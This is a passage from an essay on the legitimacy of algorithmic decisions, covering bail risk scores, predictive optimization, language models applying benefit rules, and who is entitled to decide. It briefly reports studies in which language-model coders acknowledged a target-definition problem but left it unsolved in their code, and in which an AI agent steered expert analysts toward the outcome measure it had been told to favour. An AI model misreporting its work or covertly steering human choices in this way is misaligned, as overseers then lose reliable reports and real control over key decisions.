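Sometimes there are no written rules to code, because people have always judged cases informally. A developer can then train a model on their past judgements. Essay-grading software, for example, learns to give the marks that teachers gave to similar essays. It can smooth out differences between strict and lenient teachers.

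But the model also learns the teachers' prejudices and makes them look objective. It may also reach the same marks in a different way. Good essays often use sophisticated vocabulary, so a model could match most of the teachers' marks by rewarding unusual words, without checking whether the argument makes sense or the facts are right. Barocas and colleagues conclude that such systems can be both too much like human judges and too different from them.

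Automating essay grading removes the link between the mark and a reason for it. A teacher who gives a low mark can point to the paragraph where the argument fails. Even a student who writes a creative essay and gets a perfect score loses something, because nobody has read her work.

### Learning a rule from outcomes

The remaining kind, which Barocas and colleagues call predictive optimization, learns a rule that predicts a chosen target rather than starting from existing rules or judgements. COMPAS and the hospital algorithm that predicted costs both use it.

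This approach offers a response to the objection that a rule has no good reason behind it. Each criterion is included because it helps predict the target, and anyone with the data can measure how much it helps. Rules written by committees can lack such a reason. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities give veterans priority over households especially burdened by rent, and rarely explain why, although helping those households seems closer to the basic purpose of housing aid. If the authorities had to name a target, they would have to state their aim, which is the benefit that Abebe and colleagues call formalising.

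A drawback of automation is that it leaves people less to deliberate about. An admissions committee can argue over how much hardship, talent or leadership should count. A college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades has settled most of that argument by choosing grades as its target. It could combine several aims in one target, but Barocas and colleagues say that such combinations quickly become unwieldy and rarely get much debate.

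A criterion can also predict well and still be a bad reason for a decision. A death in the family may cause money troubles that make a car-insurance claim more likely. Yet many American states limit insurers' use of such events, which people cannot control.

Control also matters for what computer scientists call recourse, a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something about themselves. Nobody can change their country of birth. A loan applicant could move to a neighbourhood that the lender's model scores more highly, but only if she can afford it. But criteria based on things people can easily change are often easy to game, as when students prepare for a test without learning the subject.

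Contestation, unlike recourse, means arguing that the decision was wrong. The defendant in the opening example may have neither, because there may be no mistake in the file to correct and nothing the defendant can do before the hearing to stop resembling people who missed theirs. Whether the prediction is accurate enough to justify acting on it is a separate question, which depends on how predictable individual lives are.

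### Where language models fit

Language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, fit more than one of these kinds. When an agency gives a model the written rules for a benefit and has it decide cases, the aim is to apply those rules. But the model interprets the rules using patterns from human writing, which is closer to imitation. The same is true when a teacher gives a model a marking scheme. The model can take account of an unexpected fact that has no field on a form, such as an amputation, but the institution can no longer count on consistency, which was the main reason for turning rules into code.

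Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured the loss. Two language models and a third system that gives probabilities instead of text decided whether American consumers who complained about financial companies should get nothing, a non-monetary remedy, or money. All three systems had the same written definitions of these outcomes. Priest had each complaint rewritten in 36 styles to sound like writers of different ages, places, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact.

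Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Yet the rates at which different groups received money differed by no more than half a percentage point. An ordinary bias audit would have found almost nothing wrong, even though some people's compensation depended on their choice of words. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style nearly removed one model's education and class gaps but did not make individual decisions more stable.

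Relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect on the decisions as style, so the decisions were far from random. Some rewrites altered facts, but the instability persisted among those that passed a check by two other models. Priest tested the language models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger and may be more consistent.

State agencies are already experimenting with AI. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho describes one agency's claim that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules" and cleared a massive backlog in a month. Faster decisions matter to people waiting for help. But if the claim is accurate, no official wrote the version of the rules that the system applies, so the agency can check that version against the law only by testing the system's decisions.

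Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia use AI to flag possible problems in food-stamp cases. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Because the rate includes underpayments, recipients share the goal of correct payments, but not a state's interest in saving money through checks so demanding that eligible people go without benefits.

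In hiring, language models may bring back the problem that Creel and Hellman described, even if employers use different vendors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that their shared biases exclude some groups from every employer more often than other groups. But the hiring results in *Correlated Errors* come from simulations, so they are weaker evidence than the pymetrics records.

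Language models also help to build predictive systems. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic by asking them to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. For instance, a child-welfare office wants to know which children will come to harm if it does nothing, but its records include children who were safe because it stepped in. A predictive model trained on all the records may rate similar children as low risk, and the office may then leave them without help. Under suitable conditions, training only on cases in which the office did not intervene can solve this problem.

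When the request did not mention the problem, the five newest models dealt with it in 23% of their child-welfare answers, 2% of their healthcare answers and 78% of their employment answers. In more than half of all their child-welfare answers to such requests, they acknowledged the problem in the explanation but did not solve it in the code. When the request spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the method, models got it right at least 99% of the time.

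A competent analyst could catch this but may not. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour. The choice of target is the main decision that predictive optimization leaves to human deliberation, and analysts may be handing that to AI agents too.

### What a decision-maker must show

For decisions that seriously affect people's lives, Barocas and colleagues put the burden of proof on the decision-maker, which must explain how the system's target relates to goals that everyone with a stake can agree on, show that the system is accurate in actual use, and give people ways to challenge or change the outcome. They think many institutions could do this but avoid it because of the cost, as Narayanan says of appeals.

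The requirements are less demanding when little is at stake. A bank that looks for card fraud may block a purchase because the customer's location has suddenly changed. In the United States, a customer's liability for fraud is capped at $50 under certain conditions, so the bank bears most of the cost of errors and can reasonably decide how many to tolerate. The exemption depends on the consequences, not the technique, so an agency that used the same method to stop someone's food stamps would have to meet the full standard. A blocked card can still be serious for a traveller with no other way to pay, which gives the bank reason to offer a quick way to unblock it.

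Governments often fall short of the standard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had to sue for information about an AI-driven programme that requires approval before certain treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the records show a need for stronger legal limits. In Arkansas, the system that replaced the home-care algorithm found 30% of home-care recipients ineligible, and many lost their care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

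Software can also help people hold an agency to its own rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks California's explanations of its food-aid decisions against the written law. The explanation in the official notice is often the only one an applicant sees.

### Legitimate or only well run?

Suppose Arkansas had met the conditions on accuracy and challenge, so that the code had no errors, the hours of care closely tracked each person's needs relative to everyone else's, and care continued during an appeal. The state could still have halved everyone's hours by spending less. A person could have argued on appeal that the software had misjudged her needs, but not that the state was giving everyone too little. Accuracy and a right of appeal would have spared many people in Arkansas harm, but they would not have settled whether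 the state may ration care in this way.

The condition about goals goes further, but it is hard to apply. Taken literally, it requires everyone with a stake to agree, and few defendants would agree to detention based on a risk score. Under a looser reading, the goals need only be defensible, but then somebody has to judge which ones are, and Barocas and colleagues do not say who. They also use legitimacy in two senses. They define the question as whether using a system is morally justifiable. But they also say a firm needs legitimacy because it faces trouble when the public thinks it has none, and good advertising could prevent that trouble.

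Calo and Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures give agencies power because of their expertise and their ability to respond to changing conditions. An agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand undermines the reason for giving it that power, even if its notices and hearings are in order. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient, because a state claims authority to govern through rules and reasons. These arguments do not apply to employers and lenders, whose power does not come from a legislature. They also allow an agency to use its expertise to design and test its own software.

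The textbook's conditions are therefore best read as necessary but not sufficient for consequential decisions. An institution should not use the system if it cannot meet them, and even if it does, it may still face political philosophers' objection that good procedure does not by itself give anyone the right to decide.

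## Can predictions about individuals justify decisions about them?

One of the textbook's conditions is that a system must be accurate in actual use. Barocas and Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook, doubt that systems built to predict people's futures usually meet this condition. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) argues that predictive optimization, the textbook's name for making decisions about people based on such predictions, is "presumptively illegitimate". This means that nobody should use such a tool until its developer has answered a standard set of objections.

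"Against Predictive Optimization" draws its real examples from 387 news reports, research papers, data-science competitions and other sources, which yielded 47 candidates. It studies eight of them closely because the decisions matter a great deal to people, the tools are widespread and still in use, and there is enough documentation to assess them.

| Tool | What it predicts | What the prediction affects |
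|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Rearrest or a missed court date | Release or bail before trial |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care or repeated reports within two years | Whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Who gets a job or another interview |
| EAB Navigate | Whether a student will stay or graduate | Who gets extra help |
| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Who gets a loan, and at what rate |
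| Facebook suicide prediction | Whether an assessor would see a high risk of suicide | Who gets a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Who gets extra care |
| Velogica | Death or a lapsed policy | Who gets life insurance, and at what price |

### Seven recurring flaws

Wang and colleagues list seven flaws they expect in almost any tool of this kind. The most basic is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave school because her family is moving, and tutoring won't change that. The decision can also affect the outcome. A judge who sets a higher bail because a defendant seems risky may make that person more likely to reoffend.

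Another flaw is a target that measures the wrong thing, such as arrests when the court cares about crime. In hiring, "job performance" may be measured by whether a flight attendant stays for a year or how clients rate a tutor, although students' ratings of their teachers are notoriously biased.

Models also fail when they are used in places unlike those their data came from. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the standard thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

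Some outcomes are hard to predict from any data, so errors are frequent. Because fairness criteria conflict, no technical adjustment can distribute these errors in a way that satisfies everyone. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decisions based only on the county's child-welfare scores would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between black and white children.

The remaining flaws concern how people respond to the tools. None of the eight seems to offer people a satisfactory way to challenge a decision. When a glitch distorted some of the Allegheny scores, the families had no way of finding out. Other people change their answers or behavior to get a better result. Defendants assessed with COMPAS are asked whether they agree that some people must be "beaten up just to send them a clear message", and they can easily guess the safe answer. LYFT, a proposed American score for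 allocating kidneys, ranked patients by the years of life a transplant would add. The proposal failed partly because it would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger had a better chance of a transplant.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight tools. In 34 of the 56 combinations, however, the evidence comes from a closely related tool or from their own analysis, partly because companies disclose little. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool account for 12 of the other 22 combinations, and Velogica for none. Wang and colleagues compiled the list of flaws from past controversies, so their method was well suited to finding recurring failures but not to finding a success.

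### Would a redesign help?

Developers can address each flaw, but Wang and colleagues argue that doing so removes what made the tool attractive. These products appeal to agencies because an agency can buy one, connect it to its records and let it run. An experiment could show which decisions help people, but a lender would have to wait years to see who defaults, and the results might not apply elsewhere. Staff could explain decisions and hear appeals, but then the process would save less labour.

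This argument shows that a good system would be expensive, not that it would be impossible to build. A county might test a tool on its own cases, pay for appeals and still prefer the result to its old methods, which may have had the same flaws.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless want developers and the institutions that use their tools to carry the burden of proof, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer. At present, journalists and campaigners usually have to show that each new system does harm. If the flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building a predictive model, we should expect them in the next model too, and it makes little sense for outsiders to have to prove harm from scratch each time. Wang and colleagues add that power over other people always needs a justification. Developers won public acceptance by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so an institution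 whose tool doesn't deliver them is exceeding the power that people entrusted to it.

As in the textbook, the burden is lighter when little is at stake. It is heaviest when a public body imposes something bad on people who cannot go elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues do not adopt a particular theory of legitimacy. They treat keeping these promises as a minimum, and a tool could meet that minimum while serving a goal that the institution had no right to pursue. In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they drop the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" and say that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". This claim is easier to defend, but it makes the case against predictive optimization depend on how well the tools work.

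### How predictable are people's lives?

A large competition in 2017 tested how well machine learning could predict what happens to families. It used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams of researchers took part. The teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. For half of the families, they also saw six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), material hardship, eviction, a parent or other carer losing a job, and that carer taking part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

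The organisers scored each set of predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is what happened to a family, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average outcome in the data that the teams had seen. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

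A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Nearly all of them were wrong about the same families, such as those with a child whose grades were unusually high or low.

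Salganik and colleagues warn that the competition covered one set of outcomes in one study, and that government records might allow better predictions. It also used 2017 methods, so its scores don't measure what current AI can do. A stronger model might find patterns that all 160 teams missed, especially if it learned from more than the competition's roughly 2,100 families. It still could not use facts that nobody recorded, or predict an illness or a factory closure that nothing in the data indicated. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers compare a complex model with a simple one and with human experts before adopting it, and a newer model would need to pass the same comparison.

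A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 families will face eviction. A model labels 200 families high-risk, and 48 of them will face eviction, as will 52 of the other 800. The model's R² is only about 0.05, yet the high-risk group contains almost half of the families who will face eviction. If a city sent a housing adviser to all 200, it would reach 48 families who needed help and do little harm to the other 152. If landlords used the same scores to turn families away, those 152 would be denied a home because of a wrong prediction. How accurate a prediction has to be therefore depends on what the institution does with it.

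Developers of commercial tools often report a measure called AUC. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who will have the outcome than to a random person who won't, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. HireVue has reported AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81, depending on the industry. The health-technology company Epic claimed 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63.

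COMPAS did little better than untrained people in a well-known experiment. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants' answers were 62% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A replication in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* produced similar figures under the original conditions, but algorithms did better when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such immediate feedback.

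### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Even a model that ranks people well may not improve their lives. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that warned public schools which students were likely to drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the system used more than 40 features but came with no guidance on how to act on the scores.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo and colleagues evaluated nearly a decade of data from the Wisconsin system. The system sorted students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data could not rule out that it had no effect. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin could have directed help just as efficiently by looking only at students' surroundings, such as their schools and districts.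 They argue that this would be true even if the individual predictions were highly accurate and the schools could offer effective help, because so much of the risk comes from those surroundings.

*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that warning systems elsewhere can reduce chronic absence and the number of failed courses. It also notes that a warning doesn't require machine learning, since a school could flag every student whose grades fall below a certain level.

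### The case for prediction in bail decisions

The best evidence for prediction comes from bail. Jon Kleinberg, who helped prove that fairness criteria conflict, and his co-authors argue that some policy decisions resemble the choice to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so a person needs only a good forecast. They see bail similarly, because a judge already knows that a jailed defendant won't miss a hearing and needs to know only who would miss one if released.

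Wang and colleagues say they have not found a real problem of this kind. They examine an earlier proposal by Kleinberg's group to predict which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement. Giving the riskiest 10% of patients' operations to others would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but it would delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or nearly four for each futile operation. The patients who received the operations instead would benefit, but whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each person would gain from surgery, which the model does not predict.

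The bail study itself is harder to dismiss. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers trained their model to predict missed court dates. "Crime" in their New York results mostly means a missed court date. The model's features included the current charge, past offences, past missed hearings and age, but not race.

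Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the top 1% for risk of missing court. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date and 62.7% were arrested for a new crime.

These figures cover only people whom judges released, and the judges may have noticed something about the others that isn't in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways.

In one analysis, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. Within the same courthouse and period, the judge who hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so different judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The next fifth detained an additional 6.6% of all their defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues then took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated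 detaining more of them, starting with those the model rated riskiest. Because all these people had been released, their behaviour was on record. Detaining an additional 2.8% of defendants in this order would match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates. Detaining an additional 6.6% would reduce missed court dates by 20.1%.

That comparison can only add detentions. To simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that each would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They then let the model decide every case:

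- With the same share of defendants in jail, "crime" would fall by up to 24.7%.
- With the same amount of "crime", the share of defendants in jail would fall by up to 41.9%. Judges had detained about 26% of defendants, so this would mean detaining about 15%.

The simulated gains included reductions in violent crime and could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities in jail. In national data on 151,461 people charged with felonies, where "crime" included rearrests, the corresponding gains were 18.8% and 24.5%.

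The assumption about detained people fails if judges jailed them for good reasons that are missing from the data, such as signs of hostility in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results even when they assumed that such hidden reasons mattered a great deal. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, then ranked defendants for release by how likely the model predicted judges were to release them. Following this ranking produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. The factors that made judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps mood or a defendant's appearance, seem to have misled them more often than they helped.

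The bail model's AUC was only 0.71, not much above the 0.68 of the rejected kidney score. A mediocre prediction can still be an improvement if the people it would replace predict worse. This weakens any argument that a score is illegitimate simply because it is inaccurate, at least where an institution will make the decision anyway. The law professor Slobogin (2023) calls the American system of pretrial detention "a travesty" and defends risk assessment as part of a reform he expects to reduce detention significantly. That reduction would be a powerful reason to use a score for people who would otherwise be jailed.

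### What judges do with a score

In the simulation, the model makes the final decision, which Kleinberg and colleagues do not propose. They expect judges to use such tools as advice, and they do not study whether judges would follow it.

After Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points within months, according to The Intercept (2020). The rise was larger among people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor who studied the change, said that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Kentucky's experience suggests that a court would obtain only part of the gains Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, and perhaps not for long. It does not refute their estimates, because Kentucky did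 not use their model.

Judges can also use a score to support what they already want to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. Under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, the judges cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. If a court made scores binding to get closer to the simulation, it would lose the good overrides made by judges like the 10%, and defendants could no longer ask a judge to consider something the records leave out.

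### How much risk would justify jail?

Kleinberg and colleagues compare two ways of choosing whom to jail, without asking how dangerous a person must be before jail is worthwhile. American constitutional law allows pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty, but it provides no method for weighing the two. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to weigh them with a survey.

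Economists often measure harm by asking how much people would pay to avoid it, but rich people can pay more than poor people. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to compare the harms of jail and crime directly, for example by choosing between a month in jail and being the victim of a robbery. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. In *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article for The Appeal, they report that nearly a third of respondents had been in jail or prison or had a loved one who had. That group's median answers were almost the same as the overall medians.

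If p is the chance that detention prevents a crime, detention does more good than harm only when

p × (harm of the crime) > (harm of the detention)

The median respondent judged a month in jail to be as bad as a serious assault. Jailing someone for a month to prevent one assault would not be worthwhile even if the assault were certain, and the actual chances are far lower. In a validation study of COMPAS, police arrested only 2.5% of people in the highest risk group for a violent offence within a month. A court that jailed 200 such people for a month would expect to prevent five violent offences while doing as much harm as 200 assaults, or 40 times the benefit.

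Arrests undercount crimes, but correcting for that would not justify the policy. If only one violent offence in four led to an arrest, the risk would be 10%, and detention would still do ten times as much harm as it prevented. A few of the offences might be much worse than an assault, though, and the survey omits wider effects such as fear in the community and the expense of running jails. Some people will also think that a defendant's suffering should count for less than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge the strength of this intuition but reply that it conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

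Better tools might identify more of the people who are dangerous. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that a model trained specifically on murder, rape and robbery could reduce those crimes by 57.3% without detaining more people. But among the riskiest 1% of defendants in New York, 4.8% of those whom judges released were arrested for one of those crimes while their cases were open. At that rate, a court that detained everyone in the 1%, possibly for months, would jail about 21 people for each such arrest it prevented.

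The survey and the simulation are compatible. Anyone persuaded by the survey should welcome a model that lets a court jail 41.9% fewer people, but should also doubt that the court is right to jail most of the people it still does.

### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

A more accurate model would address several of these objections. It would flag fewer people wrongly, justify more of the burdens institutions impose, and give hospitals and schools a better idea of whom to help. Local data would reduce the errors that arise when a tool is used in a new place.

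More accurate predictions would not show a school how to help a student, or correct a target that measures the wrong thing. They might also depend even more on facts people cannot control. Wang and colleagues cite research by Moritz Hardt and Michael Kim that found that models in many fields are hardly more accurate than predictions based only on people's circumstances.

The objection to precrime, or detaining people for predicted offences, also does not depend on how accurate the predictions are. In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) argues for a right to pretrial liberty and complains that debates about danger have led judges to treat detention as the default. If defendants have such a right, a court cannot override it just because a score is accurate or detention would do more good than harm.

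Stevenson and Mayson point out that democratic governments already confine people to prevent harm, through quarantine, immigration detention and the commitment of some people with mental illness. The Supreme Court treats pretrial detention as regulation, not punishment, so in its view the state need not show that a defendant deserves it. But quarantine differs from pretrial detention because a person can spread a disease without choosing to, while a released defendant can still decide not to commit a robbery. Someone who accepts quarantine therefore need not accept detention for predicted crimes.

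By the survey's figures, three days in jail are as bad as a robbery, so jailing a defendant for a whole month would not be justified even if a model could predict with certainty that he would rob a shop during that month if released. If the model also predicted the place and date, the police could guard the shop. Someone who thinks public safety can justify detention would at least have to ask why a warning or a guard was not enough. Someone who thinks only a past wrong can justify locking up a responsible person would object however accurate the model was.

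This objection applies less to the New York simulation than its references to "crime" suggest, because the simulation mainly concerns missed court dates. A court that detains someone to make sure a trial takes place is trying to settle an accusation about the past. But it is still jailing a person for something he has not done, and Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple reminders reduced the number of defendants who failed to appear.

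## Who is entitled to decide by algorithm?

Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often miss the difference between deciding well and being entitled to decide. Even if the New York bail model would have let courts jail far fewer people without more missed court dates, no jailer would have had a duty to obey if the researchers who built it had ordered jails to release people.

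On one view, legitimacy is a relation between someone who holds power and someone subject to it. One system can involve several such relations. For example, a judge who reads a risk score and the company that chose what the score predicts both have power over the defendant, and each needs its own entitlement.

### Why public belief is a poor guide

Many social scientists, following the sociologist Max Weber, call an institution legitimate if the public believes that it is. A survey can measure this perceived legitimacy. But someone who calls police use of face recognition illegitimate is criticising the police, and a survey showing that most people approve would not refute the criticism.

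Public belief might still be useful evidence if people were good judges of who is entitled to power. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman (2022) that gives partial evidence that they are. Participants considered an algorithmic decision illegitimate if it rested on arbitrary or morally objectionable grounds, even when the result was favourable. When the grounds were acceptable, however, they rated favourable decisions as more legitimate than unfavourable ones. A lender might therefore improve its legitimacy ratings just by approving more loans, without becoming any more entitled to judge applicants.

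In a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. The algorithm seemed fairer to participants when they could discuss and change the result, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. The participants may have had good reason to see it as fairer, since they had gained the power to overrule it. But an institution could try to get the same effect by holding a consultation that it intends to ignore.

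Stone and Mittelstadt think the public is especially likely to misjudge automated decisions. People seldom question institutions they deal with every day, software looks objective, and companies often keep their systems secret. Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until people learned what they were doing. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, because a company that depends on public support may change its behaviour to keep that support. Campaigners against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple relied on this.

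### Who decides, how, and to what end

The philosopher Seth Lazar has supplied much of the framework for asking who is entitled to decide by algorithm. His *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) defines power as one person's ability to shape another's prospects, options or attitudes when the other cannot do the same in return. Power can do good, for instance by protecting the weak from the strong, but it always needs a justification because it puts people at risk of wrongful interference, places some above others, and leaves a community less able to govern itself.

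Lazar's justification has three parts, which a bail hearing can illustrate:

- **What the power is for.** Making sure that defendants return to court is an acceptable aim. Filling jail beds for profit is not.
- **How the decision-maker uses it.** A court should stay within set limits, follow rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let defendants see and challenge the evidence.
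- **Who holds it.** A magistrate may set bail, but a passer-by with better judgement may not.

Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the right to hold power. Lazar calls that right "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for the way power is used. They agree that using power well, for good ends, does not give anyone the right to hold it.

Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate the point with a friend who spends impulsively and makes risky investments. Suppose you are an excellent investor, care about your friend, and would make every decision carefully. You would manage the money better than your friend does, but you are still not entitled to take over the bank account without something else, such as your friend's agreement.

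People can also be entitled to make a decision even if they decide badly. A girl may choose her own birthday dinner even if her brother thinks the choice unfair. Someone without an entitlement may occasionally be justified in using power. South Africa's apartheid government had no right to rule, but the need to prevent murder justified it in enforcing the law against murder. Lazar adds that a good end can excuse unauthorised power only when no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, and that even then people have some ground for complaint.

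### Have other critics confused the two?

Stone and Mittelstadt accuse several fellow critics of treating the qualities of a good decision as if they entitled someone to make it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook ties legitimacy to accuracy and acceptable goals. Wang and colleagues call predictive tools illegitimate because they fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. Calo and Citron argue that agencies undermine their claim to power when they adopt software they lack the expertise to understand. These qualities all concern how someone uses power or for what purpose. If inaccuracy makes a tool illegitimate, its developer can claim a right to decide by making the tool more accurate.

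One defence is that these critics were naming necessary conditions for legitimacy, and failing just one is enough to make a system illegitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge that Wang and colleagues say accuracy, efficiency and fairness are not sufficient. They still object that emphasising these qualities may accidentally strengthen illegitimate power. That worry is reasonable, but it does not show that Wang and colleagues confused anything.

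Calo and Citron have a stronger defence, because their argument starts with who holds power. An agency that was given power because of its expertise no longer meets the terms of that grant once it gives up the expertise. Stone and Mittelstadt accept the underlying principle, since they say that an authorisation can require fair use and that anything outside its terms is illegitimate. An agency can therefore lose its right to decide by losing its expertise, even though expertise may not have created that right. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on Calo and Citron to argue that agencies need to give reasons that people can understand, keep records detailed enough for a court to review, and let the public influence the rules.

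A more radical defence is that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative, a view that Stone and Mittelstadt attribute to philosophers including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson. In Raz's version, an authority is legitimate when following it leads people to act more in line with the reasons they already have than relying on their own judgement would. Drivers who obey a traffic officer, for example, avoid collisions that none of them could prevent alone. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, which would cover the friend's bank account.

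Somebody other than the defendant has to decide on bail. Arneson's view does not imply that the inventors of the New York model were entitled to give orders to jails, since letting anyone with a good model overrule the courts would have terrible results. Arneson and Lazar disagree about an unauthorised body that would produce better results even when every side effect is counted. Lazar thinks that people would still have a complaint, because they had no say in granting that body its power, whereas Arneson's view does not recognise that complaint.

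Results seem most important when a decision calls mainly for expertise. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss an argument that accuracy and fairness can fully account for the legitimacy of a medical referral algorithm. A patient whose eye scan goes to such a program mostly wants it to recognise disease. Criminal sentencing is different, because people disagree about how much punishment an offender deserves and how much risk the public should bear. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result before people can give power to whoever achieves the best results.

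### Consent

If making good decisions does not entitle anyone to decide, the entitlement must come from something else. Stone and Mittelstadt examine consent, public reason and democratic authorisation as possible sources, and expect different systems to need different ones. If none of them can support a system, the case for abolishing it is stronger. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after considering his COMPAS scores, and his case shows how each source would work.

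Consent reconciles power with freedom because the person subject to the power has chosen it. The choice must be informed and voluntary, and Loomis's consent would have been neither. Publishing Northpointe's secret formula might not have helped much, because many people would struggle to understand a technical explanation, and informed consent may also require knowing where the data came from and how the court uses the scores. His consent would not have been voluntary because he could not take his case to a court that did not use COMPAS.

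Loomis did not consent to the use of COMPAS, but he did not consent to the judge either. States punish people without their agreement, so anyone who rejects COMPAS for lack of consent would have to reject ordinary criminal courts too. Consent is a better test of legitimacy for private lenders. A borrower has a real choice if one lender uses software to decide on loans, another does not, and both say so. That choice disappears when every lender uses software or the only alternative is impractical. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so relying on consent would leave them the most exposed to illegitimate systems.

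Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can work only when little is at stake. The law could make consent workable in somewhat more cases by guaranteeing people an alternative. New York City's audit law requires notice to candidates but does not guarantee them an alternative.

### Public reason

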